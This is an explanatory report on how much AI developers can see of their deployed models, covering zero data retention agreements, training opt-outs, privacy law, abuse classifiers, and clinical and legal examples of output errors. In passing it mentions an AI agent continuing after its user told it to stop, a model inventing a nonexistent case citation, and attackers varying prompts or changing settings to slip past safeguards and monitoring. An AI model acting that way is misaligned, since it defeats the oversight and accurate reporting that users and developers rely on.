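# What AI developers can see of their models in use: zero data retention, training opt-outs and privacy law

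## What a developer can see of a model in use, and what limits it

A large language model is a program, trained on a large amount of text, that answers written requests with text. The companies that train the leading models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, test each one before release. People then use it in ways that no test covered, and records of that use are one of the main ways a developer learns what the model gets wrong and who is abusing it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives two reasons why better testing does not remove the need for these records: tests mostly take place in controlled conditions, and a model can answer the same request differently on different occasions.

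Developers do not see all of this use. A business can negotiate an agreement under which the developer stores nothing, a user can switch off training on their chats, privacy law restricts what anyone may do with a medical record, and many customers reach the model through another company's servers. These restrictions remove different things from view, but they are easy to confuse. For instance, a promise not to train on a conversation can be mistaken for a promise not to store it.

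### The path of one request

A hospital doctor might want a summary of a patient's record before an appointment. The hospital is the customer, an organisation that uses the model under a business contract, and the doctor is the user. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a system that Stanford Medicine runs for this purpose. The doctor opens a tab in the electronic health record, picks a time range and the kinds of data to include, and types a question. The hospital's software gathers the matching notes, lab results and orders, adds them to the question and chooses a model to send it all to. If the record is too long for the model to take in at once, the software splits it into chunks. ChatEHR had more than 3,400 active users in July 2026, according to the project's web page (Shah Lab, *ChatEHR*).

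The developer sees only the finished prompt, not this preparation, and a summary can go wrong before the model receives any text. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, San Diego, analysed doctors' written comments on 147 summaries from an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, a model long since superseded. They counted 46 complaints of missing information and 27 about technical limits, chiefly a cap on length. One doctor got a summary of only two notes. A developer who saw that prompt and answer might have found nothing wrong, because the answer could have been a fair summary of those two notes.

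When the prompt arrives, real-time classifiers score it. These automated checks for forbidden uses work on a request or an answer as it passes through, so they need no stored history. The developer learns a category and a score. For the patient summary, the classifiers presumably flag nothing, whether the summary is right or wrong.

The model then generates its answer and the hospital's software displays it. The prompts, uploaded files and outputs are the content. Even if nobody keeps the content, the exchange leaves metadata such as times, token counts (tokens are the word fragments that models process), account names and error codes. OpenAI makes this distinction in its developer documentation, where "system data" covers account details, billing and usage statistics that contain no customer content. Stanford's engineers got response times and timeouts from metadata, but to judge the quality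 of the answers they had to process the session logs, including the content.

The distinction between content and metadata is not always clear. A classifier's score is derived from content and can be kept longer than the content itself. According to *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for up to two years and the scores for up to seven. Anthropic's *API and data retention* also warns healthcare customers that file names can contain a patient's details.

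Unless the contract rules it out, the developer next stores the content in one of two forms. Abuse-monitoring logs hold it for a limited time, commonly 30 days, so that the developer can enforce its rules. Application state is content that a product feature needs, such as a saved thread or an uploaded file. After a complaint, a developer can use stored content to reconstruct what happened. It can also compare requests with each other, which it can't do if it only checks them one at a time. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards.

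A person at the developer may then read some of what the company has stored, and can notice things that no one built a classifier for. For Covered Models, Anthropic's name for models capable enough to need special monitoring, no staff can read stored conversations by default. Reviewers must go through a controlled and logged path, for example after an automated system flags possible harm. One of the San Diego summaries described a patient's heart-valve disease as moderate where the cardiologist had written "severe". That mistake is dangerous, but a reviewer would probably never see it, because it contains nothing that a classifier for harmful requests would pick up.

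Aggregate analysis works on many conversations at once and shows staff only the patterns. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a tool that groups conversations by topic and gives analysts descriptions of the groups. The company used it to find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules, and to learn that its classifiers sometimes missed violations in translation requests. A developer could use a tool like this on hospital traffic to learn that doctors ask for summaries more than anything else, and perhaps that many of them come back with a correction. The tool alone would not show which summaries were wrong.

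Finally, a developer that is allowed to train on the conversation can use it to improve the next model, though people might never find out what the old one got wrong. Training on a faulty summary that nobody marked as faulty is more likely to harm the next model than to improve it.

### Five permissions

The developer needs up to five separate permissions along this path: to process the content, store it, scan it automatically, let staff read it and train on it. For each permission, the table gives one real arrangement in which the developer has it and one in which it does not. An API (application programming interface) is the channel through which a customer's software sends requests to a model.

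| Permission | Developer has it | Developer lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Process | OpenAI's own API | Anthropic's Claude on Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon is the data processor |
| Store | OpenAI's API by default, for up to 30 days | The same API under zero data retention |
| Scan automatically | OpenAI's API under zero data retention, one interaction at a time | Anthropic's Clio analysis, for trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements |
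| Let staff read | OpenAI's "Safety Retention", for content that classifiers flag | OpenAI's "Private Retention", unless the law requires review |
| Train | OpenAI's API, if the customer opts in | OpenAI's API by default |

Storage, automated examination and staff access can be combined in different ways, which causes confusion. Zero data retention (ZDR) is an agreement that the developer does not store a customer's content after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) states that automated systems still evaluate each interaction under ZDR. Under Private Retention, by contrast, OpenAI stores the content in encrypted form and automated systems examine it, but staff may not read it.

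Ordinary API customers are promised that their data won't be used for training, but not that nobody will read it. According to OpenAI's answers to customers, in a copy ConductAtlas captured in July 2026, access is limited to specialised contractors and to employees who need it for engineering support, abuse investigations or legal compliance. Of those purposes, only engineering support has much to do with wrong answers.

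The permissions partly depend on each other, since staff cannot read data that nobody kept. However, under all of these arrangements, OpenAI retains an uploaded image for manual review if a scan suggests that it shows child sexual abuse.

### Misuse and output errors

A developer searches these records for misuse and for output errors. Misuse is use that breaks the developer's rules, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. Here it also includes an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) continuing after its user has told it to stop. An output error is a wrong or harmful answer to someone with legitimate aims. Rao and colleagues similarly distinguish security monitoring, which looks for attacks and misuse, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether a system still works as intended.

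The developer wrote the rules, so it can often recognise misuse from the requests alone if it has enough of them and some idea of who sent them. People who misuse a model make this harder by splitting up their requests, disguising them or spreading them over several accounts. Nobody is hiding output errors, but the developer can struggle to recognise them because the facts needed to check an answer are often outside the conversation.

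For example, in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study with simulated primary-care records, one AI summary mentioned a decision to step up a patient's diabetes medication because of worsening control. This was plausible, but a clinician who went back to the full record found that the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the drug, and that the repeat blood test was still to come.

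Summaries are the easier case, because anyone who holds the source record can check them against it. Shah and colleagues' method splits each summary into single claims and looks for support for each one in the patient's record. In 719 summaries from autumn 2025, they found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, of which 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it; half of the summaries had at most one unsupported claim. (Doctors make mistakes in summaries too. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, blinded reviewers rated the model's one-line summaries above the physicians' for accuracy and completeness.) A developer with stored content could run much the same check, at least against the part of the record that the hospital sent. Without stored content, it could run the check only when the summary is generated.

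Advice is harder to verify than a summary. If the doctor asks which diagnosis fits the symptoms, it may take a biopsy weeks later to show whether the answer was right, and the developer never hears about the result. Rao and colleagues found that reliable labels of right and wrong are often late, expensive or unavailable once a system is in use. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, adds a problem specific to clinics, which is that the system's recommendation may change what happens to the patient. If the doctor follows the model's suggestion and the patient recovers, that does not prove the suggestion was correct.

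The remaining source is user feedback, and users give little of it. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes et al., 2026) examined 74,729 interactions with a model inside a hospital's record system, of which only 1,196 (1.6%) had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The ratings are also not a representative sample, because residents used the system a great deal but seldom rated it, while nurses rated it more often. A thumbs-down does not prove that the model made an error, since users also reject correct answers whose style or focus does not suit them. Positive ratings can mislead too. In San Diego, doctors marked some summaries as positive but criticized them in written comments.

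Users can report only the errors they notice. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom regularly used generative AI, mostly ChatGPT, to write clinical documents. These users estimated that they checked 70% of outputs line by line, and 36 of them had come across at least one clinically relevant error. Those who trusted the tools more checked less. Experience helps only partly. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly, but only 46% when what they took to be an AI system suggested a wrong category. The system was a simulation with a high error rate, so those figures do not carry over to a real clinic, but the direction of the effect is hard to dismiss. Omissions are harder to detect than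 inventions, according to Kahl and colleagues, since a reader can look up a false statement but has nothing on the page to show that something is missing.

### Where the restrictions come from

User settings and contracts both limit what reaches the developer. People on consumer plans can refuse to have their chats used for training, and they can delete them. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that deleted chats leave the company's storage within 30 days. Business contracts can restrict the developer further. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* rules out training on business data by default, and qualifying organisations can also negotiate zero retention.

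Legal limits apply whatever the developer and customer prefer. In the United States, the health-privacy law HIPAA governs how a hospital may share patient data with a supplier. It does not forbid storage outright, and Anthropic tells customers with a HIPAA agreement that they do not also need zero retention. If the model runs in another company's cloud or on a classified network, the records may stay there, where the developer cannot see them.

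Three of these restrictions can apply to the hospital's request at once, but when someone asks a consumer chatbot for crossword hints, the only restriction may be a setting they can change. Some of the evidence suggests that developers see least where mistakes do the most harm. In 2026, Anthropic let outside research groups study its usage data in aggregate. Each project covered roughly 250,000 conversations, none of them from Team, Enterprise or API customers.

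The rule for Covered Models, by contrast, requires even ZDR customers to accept 30 days of storage if they want Anthropic's most capable models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI is trying to avoid such a rule. But both companies designed these measures around misuse. They decide how closely to watch a model by how much harm it could do if misused, without considering the harm an honest mistake could cause in a hospital.

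A developer's inability to see its model in use would matter less if the customer monitored the model. A hospital has access to the record, the prompt, the answer and the patient, and Stanford uses them to look for errors, though it may be unusual in doing so. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, in which only 9% included a plan for surveillance after deployment.

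## Training opt-outs in consumer products

People who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini at home cannot negotiate a contract with the developer, but they can change their settings. The best-known setting is the training opt-out, which stops the developer from training its models on that person's conversations. Opting out does not change how long ChatGPT keeps saved chats, but it cuts Gemini's storage of new chats from a default of 18 months to three days. All three companies still check conversations for abuse after a user opts out.

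### What changes when training is off

ChatGPT's training opt-out is a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". In November 2026 it was on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. If a user turns it off, both the user and OpenAI still keep every saved chat. Ordinary chats stay until the user deletes them, and deletion then takes up to 30 days, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

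OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* promises that the company will not train on new conversations after a user opts out, but makes no such promise about old ones. Users can delete old conversations, but this does not remove copies that OpenAI has already de-identified and separated from the account. Voice mode and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, each have their own switch, so a programmer who opts out in ChatGPT may still be sharing context from a coding environment.

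In December 2026 OpenAI listed four reasons for which authorised staff and contractors could open consumer content: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support and troubleshoot the product, to handle legal matters, and to improve the model. Opting out of training removes only the last reason. Automated checks continue. OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, updated in September 2026, lists monitoring "any Content" for misuse among the company's purposes and makes no exception for people who have opted out.

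Google controls both training and storage through one setting, Keep Activity. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in June 2026, while the setting is on, Google saves chats for 18 months unless the user picks another period, and may train on them. It also sends some chats to human reviewers, who judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user deletes all their chats.

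When Keep Activity is off, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours and does not train on them. Reviewers no longer see them to improve answers, but may still see them to protect Google, its users or the public. Turning the setting off also makes Gemini less convenient. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* gives the example of a user who starts a conversation about a health concern on a Friday evening and cannot resume it the following week. Gemini also loses its connection to Google Workspace, and Gemini Spark, an agent that can operate a remote browser and computer, does not run.

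Anthropic's opt-out reaches further back than the other two. When a Claude user turns training off, the company stops using both old and new chats in future training runs, but does not remove them from runs already under way or from finished models, according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*. If a user leaves training on, only a small number of staff involved in training can access the chats, after the company has removed the link to the user's ID, according to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*.

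| | ChatGPT (November–December 2026) | Claude (May–August 2026) | Gemini (June–August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats the opt-out covers | New ones | New and old ones | New ones |
| Storage with training on | Until the user deletes the chat | Up to 5 years for de-identified training copies | 18 months by default; up to 3 years for reviewed chats |
| Storage with training off | No change | 30 days in one document, no stated period in another | 72 hours |
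| What a thumbs-up or thumbs-down sends while training is off | The whole conversation | The whole conversation, kept for up to 5 years | Context including the last 24 hours of chats, kept for up to 3 years if reviewed |

### Anthropic's change of 2025

The entry for Claude is uncertain because Anthropic changed its policy. Anthropic used to train on a consumer chat only if the user opted in or reported the chat, or if the company's safety systems flagged it.

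At the end of August 2025, Anthropic told users on its Free, Pro and Max plans that they would have to choose whether to let it train models on their chats. They had until 8 October, after which they could not keep using Claude without choosing, according to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). The original deadline was 28 September, and Anthropic's log of policy changes, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, records the extension. The change did not affect business, government or education customers.

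Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice, but the default was to allow training. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI will start training on your data soon* (2025) described a pop-up with a big blue "Accept" button that opted the user in, and a smaller toggle for refusing. Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* reported that new users saw the same default when they signed up. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, called it a move from opt-in to opt-out. That seems the fairer description, because although everyone had to make a selection, users who clicked the most prominent button agreed to training.

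Anthropic would also keep chats for five years if the user allowed training, and for 30 days, as before, if the user refused. The new terms covered only new or resumed chats. Anthropic said the data would improve safety by making its detection of harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. It also wanted to improve coding and reasoning in future models.

The five-year limit still applies, though by July 2026 Anthropic described it as a limit on de-identified data in its training pipelines. It is less clear whether the 30-day limit does. In October 2025, Anthropic's storage terms explicitly limited how long its back-end systems kept the chats of people who had opted out to 30 days. The July 2026 version omits that limit. It gives 30 days as the time a chat takes to disappear after the user deletes it, and sets no period for chats that an opted-out user doesn't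 delete. Yet *Data usage*, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, still gave the 30-day period in May 2026. Anthropic may have changed its practice in between, or one document may be out of date. Users who want to be sure that a chat is gone can delete it.

### Meta AI

Meta has offered its users less control. Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023) said that both automated tools and people review interactions with the company's AI. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that only users in Brazil and Europe could opt out of training. Everyone else could delete their conversations, which Meta said it would then leave out of future training.

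Fortune (2025) reported Meta's announcement that from 27 May 2025 it would train on European users' public posts and their conversations with Meta AI unless they used their right to opt out, which they do by submitting an objection form. According to a 2025 copy of the form, Meta applies an objection to all accounts in the same Accounts Centre, but it may still process information about the objector that appears in other people's public posts and photographs.

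Meta uses these chats for more than training. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, reported that Facebook had extended its privacy policy to cover the prompts, responses and feedback people exchange with Meta AI.

### Ratings, flagged chats and temporary chats

Users who have opted out of training can still share their conversations with the developer by rating an answer. If they press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic also collects the entire conversation and may train on it after separating it from the user's ID, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. Google collects the last 24 hours of chats, including any uploaded files and data from connected apps that they contain, so feedback on one answer may also share unrelated chats.

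These ratings are useful for finding output errors, because a user has marked something as wrong. But there are few of them, as Unell and colleagues found in their hospital, and there is no obvious reason to expect many more from people who have chosen to share less.

The opt-out also doesn't cover content that looks dangerous. Anthropic may use flagged conversations to train the models its safety team works with, even if the user has opted out. Its privacy policy, in an extract archived by ConductAtlas, also allows it to use them for AI safety research. OpenAI has a narrower exception for its Trusted Access programmes, such as Daybreak Blue, which support sensitive work. OpenAI may train on Daybreak sessions on a personal account to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse, even if the user has switched training off. The opt-out still applies to the user's ordinary chats.

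Temporary chats let people opt out of training one conversation at a time. OpenAI may keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and Google keeps them for 72 hours. Claude's incognito chats are not used for training even when the account setting allows it. If a ChatGPT user saves a temporary chat, it loses this protection and becomes an ordinary chat under the account's usual settings.

### Who opts out

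OpenAI, Anthropic and Google explain in detail how to opt out, but their instructions don't give the share of users who do. The evidence on the rate is indirect. People tend to leave default settings alone, especially when they have to look for them in a menu, which suggests that most personal ChatGPT accounts still have training on. This reasoning is weaker for Claude, because in 2025 every existing user had to respond to a pop-up that contained the training toggle. Some Gemini users who would prefer to opt out presumably don't, because they want to keep their chat history.

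A 2025 study by Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford examined companies' rules rather than users' behaviour. Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* reports the study's finding that six leading US developers fed user inputs back into their models, and that some gave consumers no way to refuse. The researchers also criticised long storage periods, training on children's data and a lack of transparency. King warned that companies may collect sensitive information even when it is in a separate uploaded file, and the article advises people to opt out wherever they can.

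If the people with the most sensitive conversations opt out of training, the data will lose a disproportionate number of conversations about subjects like illness, debt and legal trouble. Temporary chats probably add to this effect, because someone who leaves training on can still use one to ask about a biopsy result. People who are familiar with software settings are also more likely to find the opt-out, and programmers who work with an employer's code have a reason to use it. The remaining data would then contain too much casual use and too little of the use in which a wrong answer could do serious harm.

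This is only a plausible guess, and some pressures work in the opposite direction. Users have to leave Keep Activity on if they want Gemini to work with their Workspace email or Spark to carry out tasks for them. Google can therefore still choose to train on the uses in which the model can do the most on a person's behalf. At least at Meta, the right to refuse has also depended on where the user lives. How much all this distorts an estimate of the model's error rate depends on how many chats are missing and how much they differ from the rest.

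### How much the developer stops seeing

Developers can mostly still detect misuse by users who opt out of training. Automated checks still run, staff can still investigate abuse, and Anthropic can still use flagged conversations to help train its safety models. OpenAI also still has the user's stored history after an opt-out, but Google loses some of it. If a Google investigator learns of an attack a week late, the attacker's earlier chats may be gone, unless Google had already kept them under its exception for security and abuse prevention. A person planning to misuse Gemini could turn off Keep Activity for that reason.

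The claim is stronger for output errors, because opting out stops the review that might find them. Suppose Gemini gives an opted-out user the wrong dose for a common painkiller. Nothing in the exchange looks like abuse, so a safety reviewer has little reason to open it. The reviewers who check answers for accuracy won't see it either, unless the user notices the mistake and reports it. Opt-outs can also limit research, and one pilot study sampled only Claude Code users who had allowed training.

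Developers can still study chats in bulk when users have opted out of training. Google states that Gemini's settings do not control whether it anonymises chats and uses the resulting data to improve its services. OpenAI says it may de-identify personal data for research and to analyse how people use its products. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* mentions no exemption for people who have opted out, and adds that staff can trace results from a separate version of Clio, used for safety, back to individual accounts. A developer might learn from such an analysis that thousands of people ask about painkillers, which is a good reason to test the model on doses, but it would not learn which answers were wrong.

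The loss comes partly from how the companies built the setting. A person may object to training but not to someone checking an answer for mistakes, and in these chatbots one switch controls both. Claude Code shows that the two can be separated. After asking a user to rate a session, it may ask whether Anthropic can look at the transcript. If the user agrees, Anthropic keeps the transcript for up to six months and does not train on it.

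Meta has gone much further than an opt-out with Incognito Chat, which it announced in May 2026 for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. Meta says in *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* that it processes these conversations in a secure environment it cannot see into, and that they disappear by default. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* raises the question of who can scrutinise an AI system under those conditions. If the design works as Meta describes, its staff cannot read conversations to investigate abuse or to find errors in the AI's answers, such as a wrong dose.

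## Zero-retention agreements for business customers

Business customers, unlike consumers, can ask the developer not to store their content at all. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer zero data retention to customers they approve, but neither company's offer covers every feature.

### OpenAI's default logs and two ways to limit them

By default, OpenAI logs nearly everything that passes through its API. According to its developer documentation, an abuse-monitoring log may contain prompts, responses and metadata derived from them, such as classifier results. OpenAI can keep these logs beyond the usual 30 days if the law requires it or if the company reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

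Modified Abuse Monitoring removes the customer's content from the logs, with a rare exception for uploads that may show child sexual abuse. It does not affect application state, so features that save content still save it. ZDR removes content from the logs in the same way. Under ZDR, OpenAI also ignores any request from the customer's software to store an exchange in Chat Completions or Responses, its two main text services.

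The two controls are easy to confuse. The Responses service stores its output for at least 30 days unless the customer's software turns storage off. A company with Modified Abuse Monitoring might believe that OpenAI keeps nothing, when a month of its responses is still in application state because a programmer never changed the default.

OpenAI has to approve a customer for either control, and the customer has to accept additional requirements. OpenAI offers retention controls to "qualifying organizations", according to its page on business data. ConductAtlas recorded a change in July 2026 that added ZDR for eligible use cases to one of OpenAI's privacy clauses. OpenAI does not define qualifying organizations or eligible use cases in either place. An approved customer can choose one control for its whole organisation or set them project by project, and it can switch both off for a single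 project.

The customer also takes on some of the monitoring. It becomes responsible for making sure that its users follow OpenAI's rules, and for any moderation or reporting that the law requires. OpenAI's documentation does not make the customer responsible for looking for wrong answers.

Some customers need one of these controls mainly so that they can choose where OpenAI stores their data. OpenAI lets businesses store their content in nine regions outside the United States, including Europe, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates. To use any of them, a customer must get approval for the abuse-monitoring controls and sign an amendment on retention. In Europe, Private Retention or Safety Retention also meets the requirement. A Japanese company that only wants its data to stay in Japan therefore also takes its content out of OpenAI's ordinary logs. If many companies do this, the logs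 will under-represent business use outside the United States, and perhaps also the mistakes the model makes in Japanese or Korean.

### Features that store content anyway

ZDR covers only some of OpenAI's endpoints (the addresses to which software sends particular kinds of request). The others may keep application state even for customers with ZDR. The table groups the main endpoints by what they do.

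| Endpoint | Abuse-monitoring log by default | Application state by default | Eligible for ZDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat Completions | 30 days | None, with small exceptions | Yes, with limits |
| Responses | 30 days | At least 30 days | Yes, with limits |
| Conversations | Until deleted | Until deleted | No |
| Assistants and their threads | 30 days | Until deleted | No |
| Agents | 30 days | Until deleted | No |
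| Files and vector stores (searchable document collections) | 30 days | Until deleted | No |
| Batches | 30 days | Until deleted | No |
| Evaluations and fine-tuning jobs | 30 days | Until deleted | No |
| Embeddings and real-time voice | 30 days | None | Yes |
| Audio transcription and moderation | None | None | Yes |

OpenAI keeps threads from the Assistants service indefinitely unless the customer deletes them. After a customer deletes a thread, OpenAI takes another 30 days to remove it from its servers. It also keeps uploaded files until someone deletes them or they reach an expiry date set by the customer.

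Zero data retention (ZDR) suits single requests better than agents, because an agent that works for hours needs a record of what it has already done. OpenAI's Agents service keeps that record itself and is not eligible for ZDR. A company that wants to run an agent under ZDR can keep the history on its own servers and send the relevant parts with each request, but this takes more engineering, and some companies will presumably let the provider store the history instead.

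OpenAI stores material submitted to its evaluations service even under ZDR. A business might use the service to test a model on a few hundred questions whose answers the business already knows. Having those answers could make the test more useful for finding output errors than a much larger number of ordinary requests.

### What OpenAI still sees under ZDR

The real-time classifiers that keep running under ZDR can produce usage statistics as well as safety alerts. OpenAI reserves the right to run "any business data" through automated classifiers, partly to understand how people use its services, according to a copy of its business privacy terms that ConductAtlas captured in July 2026. The quoted clause makes no exception for ZDR, so OpenAI could learn what share of ZDR requests concern contract law, for example, without keeping any of the contracts.

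The checks can be stricter for ZDR customers than for others. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes the safeguards on models that the company rates as High or Critical for cyber risk. If any customer's suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily cut off access. For ZDR customers, it may also block individual requests, sometimes partway through the model's answer. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference there, but a likely reason is that it cannot later read what a ZDR customer sent, so it has to act at once. This probably means more interruptions for legitimate security researchers, some of whom OpenAI expects to flag by mistake.

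Since OpenAI applies thresholds to ZDR customers too, it must keep some running record of their classifier results. ZDR excludes "customer content" from the abuse-monitoring logs, but the documentation lists classifier results separately, as metadata. A ZDR customer's log may therefore include a request's high cyber-risk score but not the request itself.

To connect such scores to a person, OpenAI recommends that customers send a safety identifier with each request. This is a stable code for one end user. The customer can create it by scrambling an email address, so that OpenAI does not receive the address itself. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company can then block that user without blocking the rest of the organisation. The identifiers are optional, but without them OpenAI would struggle to tell whether a set of suspicious requests came from one person or several.

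OpenAI also keeps some content for up to 24 hours, which is too short to help with a complaint that arrives the following week. It may cache the model's intermediate calculations for a prompt, to reuse them when the next prompt begins with the same text. It encrypts this cache, stores it on the machines that run the model and deletes it within 24 hours. It keeps audio output for an hour so that a spoken conversation can continue. When software runs a request in the background, OpenAI holds the response on disk for about ten minutes so that the software can collect it.

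The lasting exception covers images that a scan flags as possible child sexual abuse material. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent material of this kind, so a customer cannot negotiate the exception away.

ZDR also binds only OpenAI. If the model calls an outside tool, such as another company's database, that company's retention policy applies to the data the model sends.

### Safety Retention

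OpenAI can withdraw ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring from a particular customer for a particular model. One way is Safety Retention, which it may impose if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It must first notify the customer in writing. It may then store content that its classifiers flag as potentially breaking its rules or the customer's agreement, and staff may read that content. Retention of other content doesn't change.

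OpenAI can start Safety Retention only in response to a severe risk, but after that a possible violation of any rule is enough for it to keep a request. The advance notice makes the measure less useful for investigations, because a customer planning an attack would know when to stop. It should work better when the customer is innocent but one of its users is not, provided the customer does not pass on the warning.

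Safety Retention helps little with output errors, because OpenAI can keep a request only if a classifier flags it first. The alternative, Private Retention, is one of the newer monitoring systems that companies have built for their most capable models.

### How Anthropic's agreement differs

Anthropic now calls its ordinary zero data retention (ZDR) agreement Legacy ZDR. It applies to models other than those Anthropic calls Covered Models. Anthropic approves each organisation separately, so a company whose subsidiary has its own account must make another request for the subsidiary.

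Without ZDR, Anthropic deletes API content within 30 days of receiving or generating it, according to its terms for businesses. Its developer documentation states that by default it does not retain conversation content at all, except for Covered Models. Both can be true because "within 30 days" sets a maximum, so a customer without ZDR cannot rely on Anthropic still having a request that is even a week old.

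Anthropic's list of features outside ZDR resembles OpenAI's. Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days, files from code execution for up to 30 days, and the transcripts of its hosted agents until the customer deletes them. ZDR also doesn't cover prompts that a customer's staff try out in the Claude Console, Anthropic's website for developers. In most cases, ZDR customers can still use these features. Anthropic treats using one as a decision to exclude that data from the agreement, which is reasonable if the programmer who made the decision knew about the agreement.

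Claude Code has a separate ZDR offer for companies on the Enterprise plan, under which Anthropic disables features that need to store prompts or responses. According to Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, the agreement does not cover a programmer who signs in with a personal account. Companies can prevent this by restricting which accounts their staff may use.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ most in what they do after a classifier flags something. Even under ZDR, Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged session for up to two years. It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, according to its article on the products that ZDR covers. OpenAI's ZDR has a standing exception only for images of possible child abuse, and OpenAI must withdraw ZDR from a customer before it can keep other flagged content. Anthropic's ordinary agreement therefore allows roughly what OpenAI allows only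 under Safety Retention, and Anthropic does not promise to warn the customer each time.

Anthropic's approach makes it easier to investigate misuse, because the evidence is still available when a suspicion arises. It also makes false alarms worse for the customer. If a classifier mistakes a toxicologist's question for an attempt to make a poison, Anthropic may keep the exchange for two years even though the customer has a zero-retention agreement.

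### A fabricated citation, three weeks later

Suppose a law firm has built drafting software on OpenAI's Responses service. On 2 March a lawyer uses it to draft a brief, and the model supports one argument with a case that does not exist. Nobody notices until 23 March, when the other side's lawyers try to look the case up. The firm asks OpenAI what went wrong.

With default logging, OpenAI probably has two copies of the answer. One is in the abuse-monitoring log, which it would normally delete by 1 April. The other is the response the service saved as application state. OpenAI's privacy terms allow authorised staff to open stored business data for engineering support, which seems to cover both copies.

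An engineer with access to the full exchange could check whether the false case was already in the prompt. The firm's software might have copied it from an old memo, in which case the model repeated an error rather than inventing one. The engineer could also see whether the software had given the model any genuine cases to cite. But to confirm that the case is false, the engineer would need to check a legal database or rely on the firm.

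OpenAI would be unlikely to find this error without the complaint. A 2025 copy of its services agreement lets it use customer content only to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. Helping a customer who reports a fault counts as providing the service. Reading through law firms' briefs to see how often the model invents cases is harder to count as that, and by default the same clause bars OpenAI from using the content to improve its services.

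With Modified Abuse Monitoring, the abuse-monitoring log no longer contains the brief, but the saved response may still exist because this control doesn't affect application state. If the firm's programmer turned off the storage setting, or used Chat Completions, which doesn't save exchanges by default, OpenAI has nothing to inspect and can't help.

Under ZDR, OpenAI has neither copy, and any cache was gone by 3 March. It can probably still tell from metadata when the firm sent a request and how many tokens the model produced. Any classifier results it kept would show an unremarkable request. Investigators could recover text from OpenAI only if the firm had uploaded its source documents through the Files service or run the draft as a batch job, because OpenAI stores those even under ZDR.

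| What OpenAI could inspect on 23 March | Default | Modified Abuse Monitoring | ZDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer in the abuse-monitoring log | Yes | No | No |
| Saved response | Yes, unless the software turned storage off | Yes, unless the software turned storage off | No |
| Documents uploaded through the Files service | Yes, unless deleted | Yes, unless deleted | Yes, unless deleted |
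| Metadata about the request | Probably | Probably | Probably |

OpenAI recommends that customers record the unique ID returned with each response, because its support team can use it for troubleshooting. With default logging, the ID may be most of what OpenAI needs. Under ZDR, OpenAI can use it to find only metadata, so the firm must also send the answer and the exact prompt, including the instructions and passages that its software added without showing the lawyer. The firm should also include the model version, the settings and the results of any searches the model ran.

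Many firms probably won't have all of this. If the firm kept only the finished brief, which a lawyer had edited, there may be no way to show whether the false case came from the model or the lawyer. Running the prompt again may not settle this. The model can give a different answer each time, so a second answer that cites only real cases doesn't show that the first one did. To estimate how often the error occurs, OpenAI would need the original prompt and would have to run it many times.

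The firm may also be unwilling to send the prompt because it contains a client's confidential business. It could remove the names and facts first, but the model might then no longer make the mistake. It might do better to write a similar prompt about an invented client and test it in a separate project with the retention controls switched off, where OpenAI's staff could examine the results. This would take a lawyer's time, and the firm, having just had to apologise to a judge, may prefer to spend that time checking its other briefs.

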